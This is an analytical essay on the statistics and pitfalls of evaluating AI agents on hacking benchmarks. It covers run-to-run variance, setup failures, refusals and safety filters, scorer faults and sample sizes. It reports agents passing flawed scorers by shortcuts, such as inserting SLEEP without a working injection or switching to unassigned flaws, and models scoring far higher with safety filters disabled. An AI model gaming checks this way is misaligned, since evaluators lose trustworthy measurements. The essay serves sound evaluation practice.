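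An agent also gets little feedback when a failed kernel exploit crashes the machine. If a sound exploit fails by chance, the agent may conclude that the approach is wrong and drop it. ExploitGym gave each model only one attempt per flaw, so it is unknown how often this happens.

ASLR did not affect ExploitGym's main scores, because Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences for that test. They then reran the successful tasks with the defences on, and Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since an agent can fail a task it solved before. If a third of the 157 successes would have failed on any rerun, as on ExploitBench's median flaw, about 52 of the 112 losses would have happened even with the defences off. Rerunning the same tasks with the defences off would separate the two causes.

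Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench runs each submission three times to account for chance in the exploit. Each run changes the addresses of the objects the exploit must find and the secret values it must return. The agent gets credit for a capability only if all three runs succeed. During the main test, 429 submissions contained a fixed address that the agent had leaked or guessed, and none earned credit.

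The rule also penalises real exploits that are unreliable. One that works 80% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing all three rounds, and one that works half the time has a 12.5% chance. Lee and Brumley accept this because they want exploits to be dependable. But an agent may submit as often as it likes and keeps any credit it earns. If it submits the exploit that works half the time ten times, it has a 74% chance of passing at least once. The three rounds are therefore better at stopping exploits that rely on fixed addresses than at excluding unreliable ones.

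Some exploits are reliable enough to remove most of the chance from the outcome. The public exploits for CVE-2023-6702, a V8 flaw, worked only some of the time, but Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost always. Lee and the writer of a public exploit had earlier discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex.

An agent with a 30% success rate may write a perfectly reliable exploit in 30% of its attempts, or it may always write one that works 30% of the time. In the second case, an attacker can reuse a single exploit without paying any more for the model. Testers can tell which it is by saving the finished exploit and running it many times without the agent.

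### Do longer tasks vary more?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because an early difference between runs has more steps in which to grow. They measured how soon runs diverged and how much total scores varied, but they did not test this expectation by comparing short tasks with long ones.

When a task is scored pass or fail, the variance between attempts is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. The task's length affects the variance only if it changes p. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and can't recover from a mistake. It completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 69 steps 50% of the time and 300 steps 5% of the time. Its results become less predictable as the task grows to 69 steps, then more predictable as failure becomes more likely. Real agents can correct mistakes, and a long run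 gives them more chances to do so.

The GAIA results fit this pattern. From level 1 to level 3, within-task variance rose from 0.05 to 0.09 for GPT-5, whose accuracy fell towards the middle of the scale, but dropped from 0.08 to 0.04 for GPT-4o, which failed almost every level 3 question. The levels differ in difficulty as well as length, so even GPT-5's rise can't be attributed to length alone.

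In cyber tests, how much an agent's results vary between identical runs seems to depend more on how close the task is to the limit of the agent's ability than on how long the task takes. Mythos Preview never failed on AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks, while the older models that Wiz Research and Irregular tested often failed on web challenges that cost only about $2 per attempt.

Length may have a clearer effect on results that aren't pass or fail. A run with more steps has more places to stop, so partial scores can vary more, as they did on The Last Ones. Running time can also vary widely among runs with the same outcome, as it did across GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs on Zero Energy.

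## When does a result come from the test setup and not from the model?

Kassianik and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 on Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks 117 times, and every attempt failed because the model refused before running a command. Its score of 0% therefore does not measure how well it can hack. These were setup failures, meaning failures caused by the environment, the model service, the scorer or a safeguard rather than by a lack of ability. Faults in the setup can also raise a score, for instance when a scorer accepts an attack that did not work.

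### How each failure shows in the logs

The test program, the target and the model service keep logs during an attempt. Most setup failures leave a trace in these logs, but the same trace can often have another cause.

| Setup failure | Typical trace | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Container does not start | Start-up error, no model turns | Hardly any |
| Target crashes | Target answers at first, then refuses all connections | The agent's own attack crashed it |
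| Tool or server missing | "Command not found", or a server name that leads nowhere | The agent mistyped the name |
| Host runs out of memory | The system kills a program, often with exit code 137 | The agent started something far too large |
| Host is too slow | Commands that normally take seconds time out | The agent chose a slow method |
| Model service fails or limits requests | Rate-limit errors, repeated retries, long gaps between turns | The model is reasoning for a long time |
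| Task is unsolvable | Every model fails, and so does a known solution | The known solution is itself faulty |
| Scorer rejects a right answer | The transcript contains the right flag, but the score is 0 | The agent never submitted it |
| Safeguard blocks the model | Refusal message or content-filter marker, few commands | The agent gave up for another reason |

A container that never starts is the easiest setup failure to recognise. In a sample of 746 failed runs on long coding tasks, *SWE-Marathon* (2026) identified 141 in which the agent had not taken a single step. Another 79, about a tenth of the sample, remained unclassified even after a language model had read the full transcripts.

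Crashed targets are harder to judge because crashing the target is a normal part of writing an exploit. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues let the agent reset the target to a clean state, so the agent loses some time after a crash but can continue the attempt. If the reset fails, the failure comes from the setup.

Tests differ on whether a timeout counts as a result or a setup failure. *KISS* (2026), a test of agents on earth-science simulations, separates runs that hit the 60-minute limit while the agent was still working from runs that lost their connection to the model, but counts both as infrastructure problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line test Terminal-Bench, treats an agent's timeout as a genuine result. It grades whatever the agent left behind, and 11.8% of those runs pass. The second approach makes more sense for a planned limit, which is part of the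 test like a token cap, but time lost to an overloaded host is a setup failure.

Setup failures can be common. *Benchmarks as Software* excluded about 27% of all runs as infrastructure failures. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. The obstacles caused at most that share of the failures, because an agent can get past an obstacle and then fail for another reason. Neither figure comes from security tests.

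### Broken tasks in public suites

Some public hacking tasks are impossible to solve because a server or file is missing. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked three suites of capture-the-flag tasks and found faults in 20 of the 340 (6%), of which they could repair only three.

| Suite | Tasks | Could not be set up | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 9 | 0 |
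| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | 8 | 2 |
| Cybench (a redistributed copy) | 40 | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the nine broken InterCode-CTF tasks need servers that no longer run. The other two involve images, which a text-only agent can't see. In NYU CTF Bench, seven tasks lack their container configuration and one lacks a required file. The Cybench fault was one wrong letter in a server's name, and the original version of Cybench doesn't have this error.

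Small faults like these can noticeably change a score. The strongest model that Zhuo and colleagues trained solved 75 of the 91 working InterCode-CTF tasks, or 82.4%. If the nine broken tasks counted as failures, the same run would score 75%. Broken tasks also narrow the gap between models, because a strong model loses tasks it would have solved, while a weak one would have failed most of them anyway.

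Other teams have found similar problems. *CyberEvolver* (2026) also left out eight NYU tasks that would not start reliably. *CTFusion* (2026) describes NYU tasks whose files point to internal networks or dead links, and *Capture the Flags* (2026) dropped some InterCode tasks because their official solutions had problems.

Faults in the test setup matter most when scores are high. In CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, agents try to reproduce known flaws, and several companies now report scores above 90% at the most commonly used difficulty level. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, attributes some of the remaining failures to limits in the test program, mismatched crash reports, or contradictions between a flaw's description and its patch. The company concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may not reflect real ability. It doesn't say how many failures have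 these causes, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

ExploitGym has a similar uncertainty because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every flaw, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible to exploit. Models exploited 239 of the 898 flaws, so at least that many are exploitable. Claude Mythos Preview's 157 successes could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 66% of the exploitable flaws.

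### When a safeguard stops the agent

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate filters that block requests or answers. A refusal or a block can end a hacking test early. Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures on Cybench. The fourth column below, calculated from their figures, excludes the refused attempts.

| Model | Refused, of 117 | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Later run |
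|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | No attempts left | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% (11 of 11) | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 99% (77 of 78) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 87% (93 of 107) | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | About 100% | – |

The later run took place after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, around July 20, 2026. Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues report account status as a test condition but don't claim it caused the change, since the date and possibly the model service also differed. Luna's score fell, which verification alone would not explain. The test logs don't record account status, so nobody can interpret the scores later unless testers note it separately.

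Leaving refusals out doesn't give a reliable estimate of ability either. Sol then scores 100%, well above the 87.2% in the later run. The 11 attempts that Sol did not refuse may have been on easier tasks, because harder tasks tend to take longer, which gives a model more opportunities to refuse.

GPT-5.5's seven refusals account for nearly all of its failures, so any differences between its three passes over the tasks probably came more from when it refused than from variation in its hacking.

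The number of refusals also depends on the test program. Kassianik and colleagues' program ended an attempt at the first refusal it detected. It detected refusals by looking for a filter marker from the model company, or for apologies and policy phrases in a reply without a command. Some of these attempts might have continued if the program had sent a second prompt.

Filters alone can greatly change a result. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws in ExploitGym with OpenAI's filters off, but none with the default filters and prompts. The filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the first command, and the rest stopped after an average of 4.4 model requests. Even with the filters off, a model may refuse tasks because of its training, as GPT-5.4 did on 36 tasks.

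Counting refusals as failures is reasonable when the question is what an ordinary customer can do with a model. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds cyber ranges automatically, uses this rule. But a company or government that wants to know what could happen if someone got around the safeguards needs to test the model without them. Fable 5's 0% would be dangerous to rely on for that purpose. In the same study, the model earned 88.4% of the points on defensive security investigations, where it refused far less often.

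### Successes that should not count

In ExploitGym, 69 of the 226 flags that Mythos Preview captured did not count, because the agent had used a flaw other than the one it was given. Wang and colleagues found that agents usually noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. Less often, an agent decided that the flaw it was given could not be exploited and searched the program for a new one.

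These extra flags are false successes only if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can exploit a particular flaw. They still show that the agent broke into the target, which may be what matters to a defender. Counting them reduces Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 from 31% (157 to 120 intended exploits) to 8% (226 to 210 flags).

Mythos Preview's count of 157 depends on a single judge model. Two judges checked most models' successes, but only one, based on Claude, checked those of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. In a comparison with human experts, this judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used a flaw other than the intended one. At that error rate, Mythos Preview's true count would be about 152. Even if the judge wrongly accepted a quarter of such exploits, the count would be 134, still higher than GPT-5.5's.

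The prompts may also have differed. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an extra instruction file, but Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts.

CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on real flaws in web applications, had scoring faults that let agents pass without a working attack. One involved SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a website's input. In the time-based version, the attacker tells the database to pause if a guess is right, for example if a password starts with "A", and learns the answer from the delay. The scorer only checked whether the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log. An agent could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in its input, even if the database never paused.

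Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that this fault inflated results by 32.5%. In another type of attack, the agent had to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. The scorer only checked whether anything had contacted the server, so the agent could pass by contacting it directly from its own container. The team became suspicious because agents passed this attack in every trial run. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. The team reported an overall reduction in overestimated performance of 33 percentage points.

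A scoring fault can affect some agents more than others, even when the same scorer grades them all. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) corrected a scorer and rechecked 4,320 attempts at agent tasks. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, but the drop for individual agents ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 points. Subtracting the average error from every score would therefore not have corrected the comparison between agents.

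Faulty tasks and scorers can also hide ability. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting a data-engineering benchmark raised one agent's score from 22.7% to 32.5% and another's from 20.2% to 32.5%, which closed the gap between them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes repairs to a science benchmark that raised most of the reported scores and lowered one. Testers who investigate only surprisingly low scores will miss faults that inflate scores.

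### Checks before, during and after a run

The first check is to run a reference solution, a script known to solve the task, before any agent starts. If it succeeds, the target works and the scorer accepts a correct answer. Inspect Evals includes reference solutions for many of the tasks in Cybench (Zhang et al.) and a program that runs them.

*EvoProbe* (2026), in which language models write new hacking tasks, warns that an agent may be unable to solve a task even when the reference solution passes the scorer. The solution may use a password or file that the agent never receives. Testers should therefore run it from the agent's machine, with only the files and network access that the agent will have.

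Testers should also run an agent that does nothing. When Zhu and colleagues did this on a customer-service test, the agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. Those tasks involved impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer counted an unchanged database as success.

Running the reference solution again after the test shows whether the setup broke during it. If the solution worked before the test and fails afterwards, every failed attempt in between needs rechecking. On a long test, running the solution every few hours narrows down when the fault began.

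Health checks do the same job continuously. A small program can contact the target every minute and record whether it answers, how much memory the host has left and how quickly the model service replies. If the target stopped answering before the agent had sent it anything, the agent didn't crash it. Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation if an outside web service that the agent uses as a tool becomes unavailable, and clearing all leftover files and data between tasks. Simultaneous attempts can also interfere with each other, so Zhuo and colleagues gave each container its own network connection.

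Some problems show up only in the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search 1,634 of them for signs of environment faults, broken instructions and shortcuts. None of their benchmarks tests hacking, but the faults they found could occur in any agent test. One benchmark required agents to leave the answer blank if they could not find the information, while the scaffold required them to return an answer and mark it "false". Some models explained why they were not answering, and the scorer treated the explanation as an answer. In eight other cases, agents found the correct answers online.

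People still need to check what the automatic search finds. Kapoor and colleagues read a sample of the flagged transcripts, which shows how often the search raises a false alarm. Reviewers also have to read some unflagged transcripts to find out how much the search misses. That sample should include runs scored as successes, since an agent that exploits a scoring fault looks like one that solved the task.

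Testers should write down which attempts they will rerun before they see any results, so that they have less room to explain away a disappointing one. *RangeFactory* retries requests after brief errors at the model service and reruns attempts that an infrastructure problem interrupted. It counts refusals, early stops and exhausted budgets as failures. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of customer-support agents, always checks for faults in the test program, such as a model service that stalls for more than 90 seconds, before it checks for mistakes by the agent.

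### Should setup failures count?

Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts, of which 80 succeed, 100 fail through the agent's own mistakes, and 20 fail because of the test setup. Its score is 40% (80/200) if the setup failures count as attempts and 44.4% (80/180) if they don't.

Counting attempts with service errors as failures shows how well the whole system works in practice, including the model service. Kassianik and colleagues did this for MiniMax M3, which had six such attempts and scored 76.5% on Cybench. Without those six attempts, its score would have been about 81%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a customer choosing a service, but it understates the model's hacking ability because a dropped connection has nothing to do with the model's skill.

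Excluding setup failures is better for measuring ability, but it assumes that these failures interrupt easy and hard attempts equally often. Long attempts are more likely to be interrupted. If the service has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, it will interrupt 1% of one-hour attempts but 14% of 15-hour attempts. Long attempts are often the difficult ones, so excluding interrupted attempts can make an agent look better than it is. In the example, if only two of the 20 lost attempts would have succeeded, the true score would be 82/200, or 41%. Without any assumption about those 20, we know only that the score would have been between 40% and 50%.

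A single report can count technical failures in one measure and exclude them from another. In the fraud and data-leakage part of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, reviewers marked a run as "NA" when a technical failure made it impossible to assess. These runs lower the pass rate, because its formula divides by all tasks, but the formula for disagreement between human and AI judges excludes them.

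Rerunning the 20 setup failures is usually better than either rule. If about 44% of the reruns succeed, the agent gains nine successes and scores 89/200, or 44.5%. That is almost the same score as excluding the failures would give, but every task keeps its planned number of attempts, and hard tasks don't drop out. An unsolvable task will fail again, so testers should repair it or remove it for every model.

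Reruns bias the score upward if testers repeat only the attempts that failed. Suppose a short outage affects 40 attempts without changing their results, and 16 succeed. If the tester keeps those 16 and reruns the 24 failures, about ten of the reruns will succeed. The score on these attempts rises from 40% to about 65%, although the agent is no better.

The fix is to decide on reruns by the fault, regardless of the result. If the rule is to rerun every attempt with an outage of more than 90 seconds, it has to include the 16 successes that had one. That costs more and can mean throwing away an expensive successful run. A tester who can't afford the reruns can publish all three counts (80 successes, 100 failures and 20 setup failures) so that readers can work out the score under either rule.

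## How many tasks and attempts does a stable estimate need?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold ten times on 500 coding tasks, and it solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run (pass@1). With five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% every time (pass^5). A tester has to choose among these measures before deciding how many attempts to run.

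### Which success rate to estimate

An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target can retry unnoticed, so pass@5 fits that case better than pass@1. pass^5 suits users who need the agent to succeed every time, such as a company that relies on it to check its network each night. pass@1 is the easiest of the three to estimate precisely.

For a decision about releasing a model, pass@k is the cautious choice, with k set by how many attempts an attacker could afford. Five attempts cost less than $2 for GPT-5.5 on Cybench, at 36 cents each, and about $1,000 for Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, at $204 each. A published pass@k score means little unless k is stated, because the score can rise but not fall as k grows.

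The choice between pass@1 and pass@5 also affects comparisons. Devstral-2, another model in the same study, had a pass@1 of 63.5% in the nano-agent scaffold and 35.4% in R2E-Gym, a gap of 28 points. Its pass@5 scores were 76.2% and about 60%, a gap of about 16 points. The temperatures were 0.2 and 0, but this difference had almost no effect on the model's pass@1.

Calculating DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 from its 34.4% average alone would give the wrong results, because its success rate differs between tasks. If it had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) would be 88% and its pass^5 (success in all five) only 0.5%.

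### The standard error

If an agent makes K attempts at each of N tasks, chance adds w/(KN) to the variance of its overall score. Here w is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and p is the agent's true success rate on a task.

The choice of tasks adds a second error, as the choice of questions does in a multiple-choice test. For a random sample of tasks it adds σ²/N, where σ² is the between-task variance. Together:

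$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + w/K}{N}}$$

Mustahsan and colleagues give the same formula. If only these particular tasks matter, the between-task variance drops out, leaving √(w/(KN)).

For example, an agent might attempt 40 tasks, about as many as Cybench has. It fails ten every time, solves ten in 30% of attempts, ten in 70% and ten every time. Its true average success rate is 50%, the between-task variance is 0.145 and the average within-task variance, w, is 0.105.

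| Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error for these 40 tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 800 | 1.1 points | 6.1 points |
| Unlimited | – | 0 | 6.0 points |

Extra attempts at the same tasks can't replace extra tasks. Even if testers knew the agent's exact success rate on all 40 tasks, their estimate of its success rate on similar tasks would be uncertain by 6 percentage points.

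A team can use the smaller error to judge whether a new version of its agent does better on the same suite, but it needs the larger one to make a claim about how well a model can hack. With five attempts per task, a model would have to score about 13 points above a safety threshold before the tester could be confident that its ability on such tasks exceeds the threshold.

Mustahsan and colleagues also include a simpler formula that treats every attempt as a separate task. For 40 tasks with five attempts each, it gives 3.5 points, which overstates the uncertainty in the score on these 40 tasks and understates it for tasks of this kind in general. Elsewhere in the paper, crediting Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), they warn that repeated attempts at one task are not independent and advise analysts to start from task averages.

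The tester can also work from task averages, by averaging the attempts at each task, taking the standard deviation of the 40 averages and dividing it by √40. The result already includes both kinds of error, so there is no need to add w/K. For the error on these tasks alone, the tester needs an estimate of w, and two attempts per task will give a rough one. The estimate is half the share of tasks on which the two attempts end differently. In the example, that share would be 21%, or about 8 of the 40 tasks, which gives a w of 0.105.

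pass@k and pass^k need more attempts for the same precision. From the same 200 attempts, the errors for these 40 tasks are 2.3 points on pass@1 and 3.0 points on both pass@5 and pass^5. With exactly five attempts, each task can add only a 0 or a 1 to pass@5, whereas pass@1 also uses the difference between one success and four.

### More tasks or more attempts?

With 200 tasks of this kind, one attempt at each would give a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 6.4 points for five attempts at each of 40 tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues give a similar example with 400 attempts, in which the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 40 attempts at each of ten tasks. They conclude that testers should use every available task before repeating any.

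Their advice assumes that a first attempt at a new task costs no more than another attempt at an old one. That holds for tasks that already exist, but hacking tasks are expensive to build. When each new task costs C to build and each attempt costs c, the error is smallest for a given total budget at:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{w}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

If a task costs $1,000 to build and an attempt costs $10, the best number of attempts per task for the example agent is eight or nine. If testers use the same tasks on ten models, each model's share of the building cost is $100, and the best number falls to about three. A shared public suite should therefore have many tasks and few attempts at each, while a private suite built for one assessment should have more attempts per task.

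### Detecting a gap between two agents

A tester who wants to compare two agents has to choose two risks. The usual choices are a 5% chance of declaring a difference between agents that are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. If one pass over the tasks has a standard deviation of σ and the gap is Δ, each agent needs this many passes:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

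On the 40 example tasks, σ is 5.1 points. Detecting a 5-point gap between two agents takes 17 passes, or 680 attempts, per agent. Those 680 attempts cost about $250 at 36 cents each, or $6,800 at $10 each. The cost doubles if the tester has to run both agents.

One pass over 2,000 multiple-choice questions would detect the same gap almost 90% of the time, even with scores near 50%, where sampling error is largest. The pass costs $1.35 if each answer is only a letter. Its result also applies to similar questions, whereas the result of the 17 passes applies only to those 40 tasks.

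Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of passes for their 500 coding tasks, using the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had measured.

| Gap to detect | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers also apply only to the tasks in the set, and they rise under a stricter standard. For a 2-point gap at the median standard deviation, a 95% chance of detection requires 15 passes instead of 9, and a 0.1% risk of a false positive requires 20.

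The smallest entries are optimistic because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. A tester can't measure it from one pass and can estimate it only very roughly from two or three, so the value has to come from earlier tests of a similar agent.

The table may suggest that large suites need less testing, but each pass over 500 tasks is 500 attempts. For a fixed set, the total number of attempts depends on w and the size of the gap, not on the number of tasks. The example agents would need about 660 attempts each whether the suite had 40 equally unpredictable tasks or 500. (Rounding up to whole passes makes it 680 for the suite of 40.)

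Telling agents apart on a single task can also take many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that their flight-delay experiment would need 39 to 113 runs of each agent. But the best program from three attempts that followed the data rules typically scored 0.0081 higher than the program from a single attempt, almost as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching to a larger model. An attacker may likewise need only a few attempts to get one good exploit, even though a tester needs dozens to rank the agents.

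### Giving both agents the same tasks

Like two models that answer the same questions, two agents are easier to compare on the same tasks, because shared noise cancels out. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends such paired comparisons for this reason. With K attempts per task by each agent, the standard error of the gap is:

$$SE_{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2 + (w_A + w_B)/K}{N}}$$

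Here the first term is the task-to-task variance of the difference between the two agents' true success rates. Suppose agent B does 10 points better than agent A on the 20 example tasks with uncertain outcomes and the same on the others, so it is 5 points better overall. With five attempts per task, the standard error of the gap is 3.3 points. If each agent had faced its own random sample of 40 tasks, the standard error would be 9.1 points. With pairing, about 20 passes are enough to detect the gap and extend the conclusion to similar tasks, slightly more than the 17 needed for these tasks alone.

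Pairing helps less when the improvement is concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose instead that agent B always solves two tasks that agent A never solves, and matches it on the other 38. The gap is again 5 points, but the standard error for tasks of this kind can't fall below 3.4 points, however many attempts the tester runs. Agent B is certainly better on these 40 tasks, but two tasks are too few to show that it would also be better on others. Such concentrated gains are plausible in hacking tests, where a new model may learn one technique that lets it solve a few more tasks.

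Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test when each agent makes one attempt per task. The test counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If one agent alone solves 9 of 40 tasks and the other alone solves 3, the test statistic is (|9 − 3| − 1)²/(9 + 3), or 2.1, which is below the 3.84 it must exceed for significance at the 5% level. So a lead of 15 percentage points on a suite the size of Cybench can be too small to rule out chance.

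Comparing more models also makes false differences more likely. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, a tester using the 5% significance level for each pair would expect about two false differences. *evalstats*, the free software that Arawjo describes, widens the intervals to allow for this.

### Six completions in ten against three in ten

AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a single long task, so there are no other tasks to average over. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, while the first version and GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10.

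The two versions of Mythos Preview had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, split 6 to 3. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the version made no difference. That probability is 37%, far above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The same calculation applies to the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of each success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval is 26% to 88% for six successes and 7% to 65% for three, so the results don't show that the success rate doubled.

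To find how many attempts would be enough, suppose that the true rates are 60% and 30%, with an average of 45%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2(0.45)(0.55)} + 0.84\sqrt{(0.6)(0.4)+(0.3)(0.7)}\right)^2}{(0.6-0.3)^2} \approx 42$$

Each version would therefore need about 42 attempts, or nearly 50 with the exact test. If an attempt cost as much as a typical run on AISI's newer Zero Energy range ($168), the 84 attempts for both versions would cost about $14,000.

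Counting completed steps may give a clearer comparison than counting full completions, because it includes partial progress. AISI plots the average number of steps completed, with a band from the worst run to the best. The band shows how much the runs differed, but not how uncertain the average is. Adding runs makes the average more certain, but it never narrows the band and may widen it.

### Tasks that resemble each other

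The formulas above assume that the tasks are independent. In hacking tests they often aren't, because several tasks may come from the same competition or need the same technique.

Firefox 147, an exploit test that Anthropic developed with the browser's maker, Mozilla, is an extreme case of overlap between tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the agent receives crashes from 50 categories in the browser's JavaScript engine, with one category as a suggested starting point, and may exploit any of the underlying flaws. It makes five attempts from each starting point, for a total of 250. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, whichever category it started from, so the 50 categories were closer to 50 prompts for one task than to 50 separate tasks.

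Removing those two flaws even raised the score of a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised them as promising but couldn't exploit them, and did better when it had to explore the others. In a test like this, replacing a couple of flaws can change the results more than adding attempts would.

A clustered standard error, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, mention as a conventional remedy, allows for groups of similar tasks. If the tasks come in groups of m and the results of two tasks in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about:

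$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If the 40 example tasks come from four competitions, ten from each, and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The 40 tasks then give about as much information as 21 independent ones. With five attempts per task, the standard error rises from 6.4 to 8.9 points. A tester with only four competitions can't estimate the correlation well, so adding tasks from new competitions is more useful than adding more from the same four.

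### Hierarchical models

AISI researchers developed HiBayES for tests that are too expensive to repeat many times. *HiBayES* reports that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens. The method fits one model to all the results, with attempts grouped within tasks and tasks within subject areas. Results from each group inform the estimates for the others, which statisticians call partial pooling.

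As a simplified example, suppose the average success rate in a group of tasks is 50%, and the statistical model gives that average as much weight as four attempts. A task with three successes in three attempts then gets an estimate of (3 + 2)/(3 + 4), or 71%, instead of 100%. With 30 successes in 30 attempts, the estimate is 94%, because the task's own results count for much more than the group average. A real hierarchical model estimates the weight of the group average from the data.

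Luettgau and colleagues tried the method on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, with four models and ten attempts per task. The models always solved some tasks and never solved others. A statistical model that let success rates vary among tasks of the same difficulty fitted the results better than one that gave them all the same rate. Luettgau and colleagues argue that t-tests, which Miller recommends for comparing models, are unreliable with fewer than roughly 20 to 30 results per group.

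In another HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score halfway between the two areas, at about 66%. A security suite with many web tasks and few cryptography tasks has the same problem, but a tester can solve it without a Bayesian model by averaging the area scores, which here also gives about 66%. The hierarchical model adds a realistic estimate of uncertainty. Its range for the overall score covers the ranges of both areas, because results from two areas are weak evidence of how Claude would do in a third.

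Luettgau and colleagues' rule for judging two agents equivalent is risky with little data. It counts them as equivalent if one agent's 95% interval lies completely inside the other's. If two agents each succeed in 5 of 10 attempts, for example, their intervals are identical, but their true success rates could still differ by more than 40 points. To show that two agents are equivalent, a tester should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check that the interval for the difference excludes differences that large.

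Hierarchical models make the best use of small samples, but they can't make up for missing data. With ten attempts on a single range, a tester has nothing to pool unless they assume that results from other models or ranges are relevant.

A simpler method is the bootstrap, the same kind of random redrawing that gave the margins for question sets. AISI uses it for its time horizons. It redraws both tasks and runs 1,000 times, recalculates the horizon each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the error band. That band may be unreliable, because bootstrap intervals in Arawjo's simulations were often wrong with fewer than 100 items, and AISI's suite of capture-the-flag tasks has 71. *evalstats* gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

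### Stopping early and using fewer tasks

Testers can save money by checking results as they arrive and stopping once the answer is clear. They need to set the stopping rule in advance, because every check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Suppose a tester compares two equally good agents after each of five equal batches of attempts and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%. Requiring significance at about the 1.6% level at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%.

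Stopping at the first success is worse. If an agent with a 30% success rate keeps trying until it succeeds, and the tester divides one success by the number of attempts, the estimated success rate averages 52%. This method can show that an attack is possible, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the attack works.

A tester might also make two attempts at every task and run more only when the two results differ. This concentrates attempts on tasks with uncertain outcomes, but it misclassifies many tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task fails both attempts 49% of the time. If the tester records two failures as 0%, records two successes as 100%, and runs eight more attempts when the results differ, the estimated success rate for that task averages 23%. On a suite of mostly hard tasks, the overall score would be too low.

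Dropping tasks in advance is safer if earlier tests show which ones are uninformative. In the 40-task example, half of the tasks always end the same way. Running only the other 20 would detect the 5-point gap with 340 attempts per agent instead of 680. The shorter suite would not show whether a new model can solve a dropped task that no earlier model could, so the tester should still run the dropped tasks occasionally.

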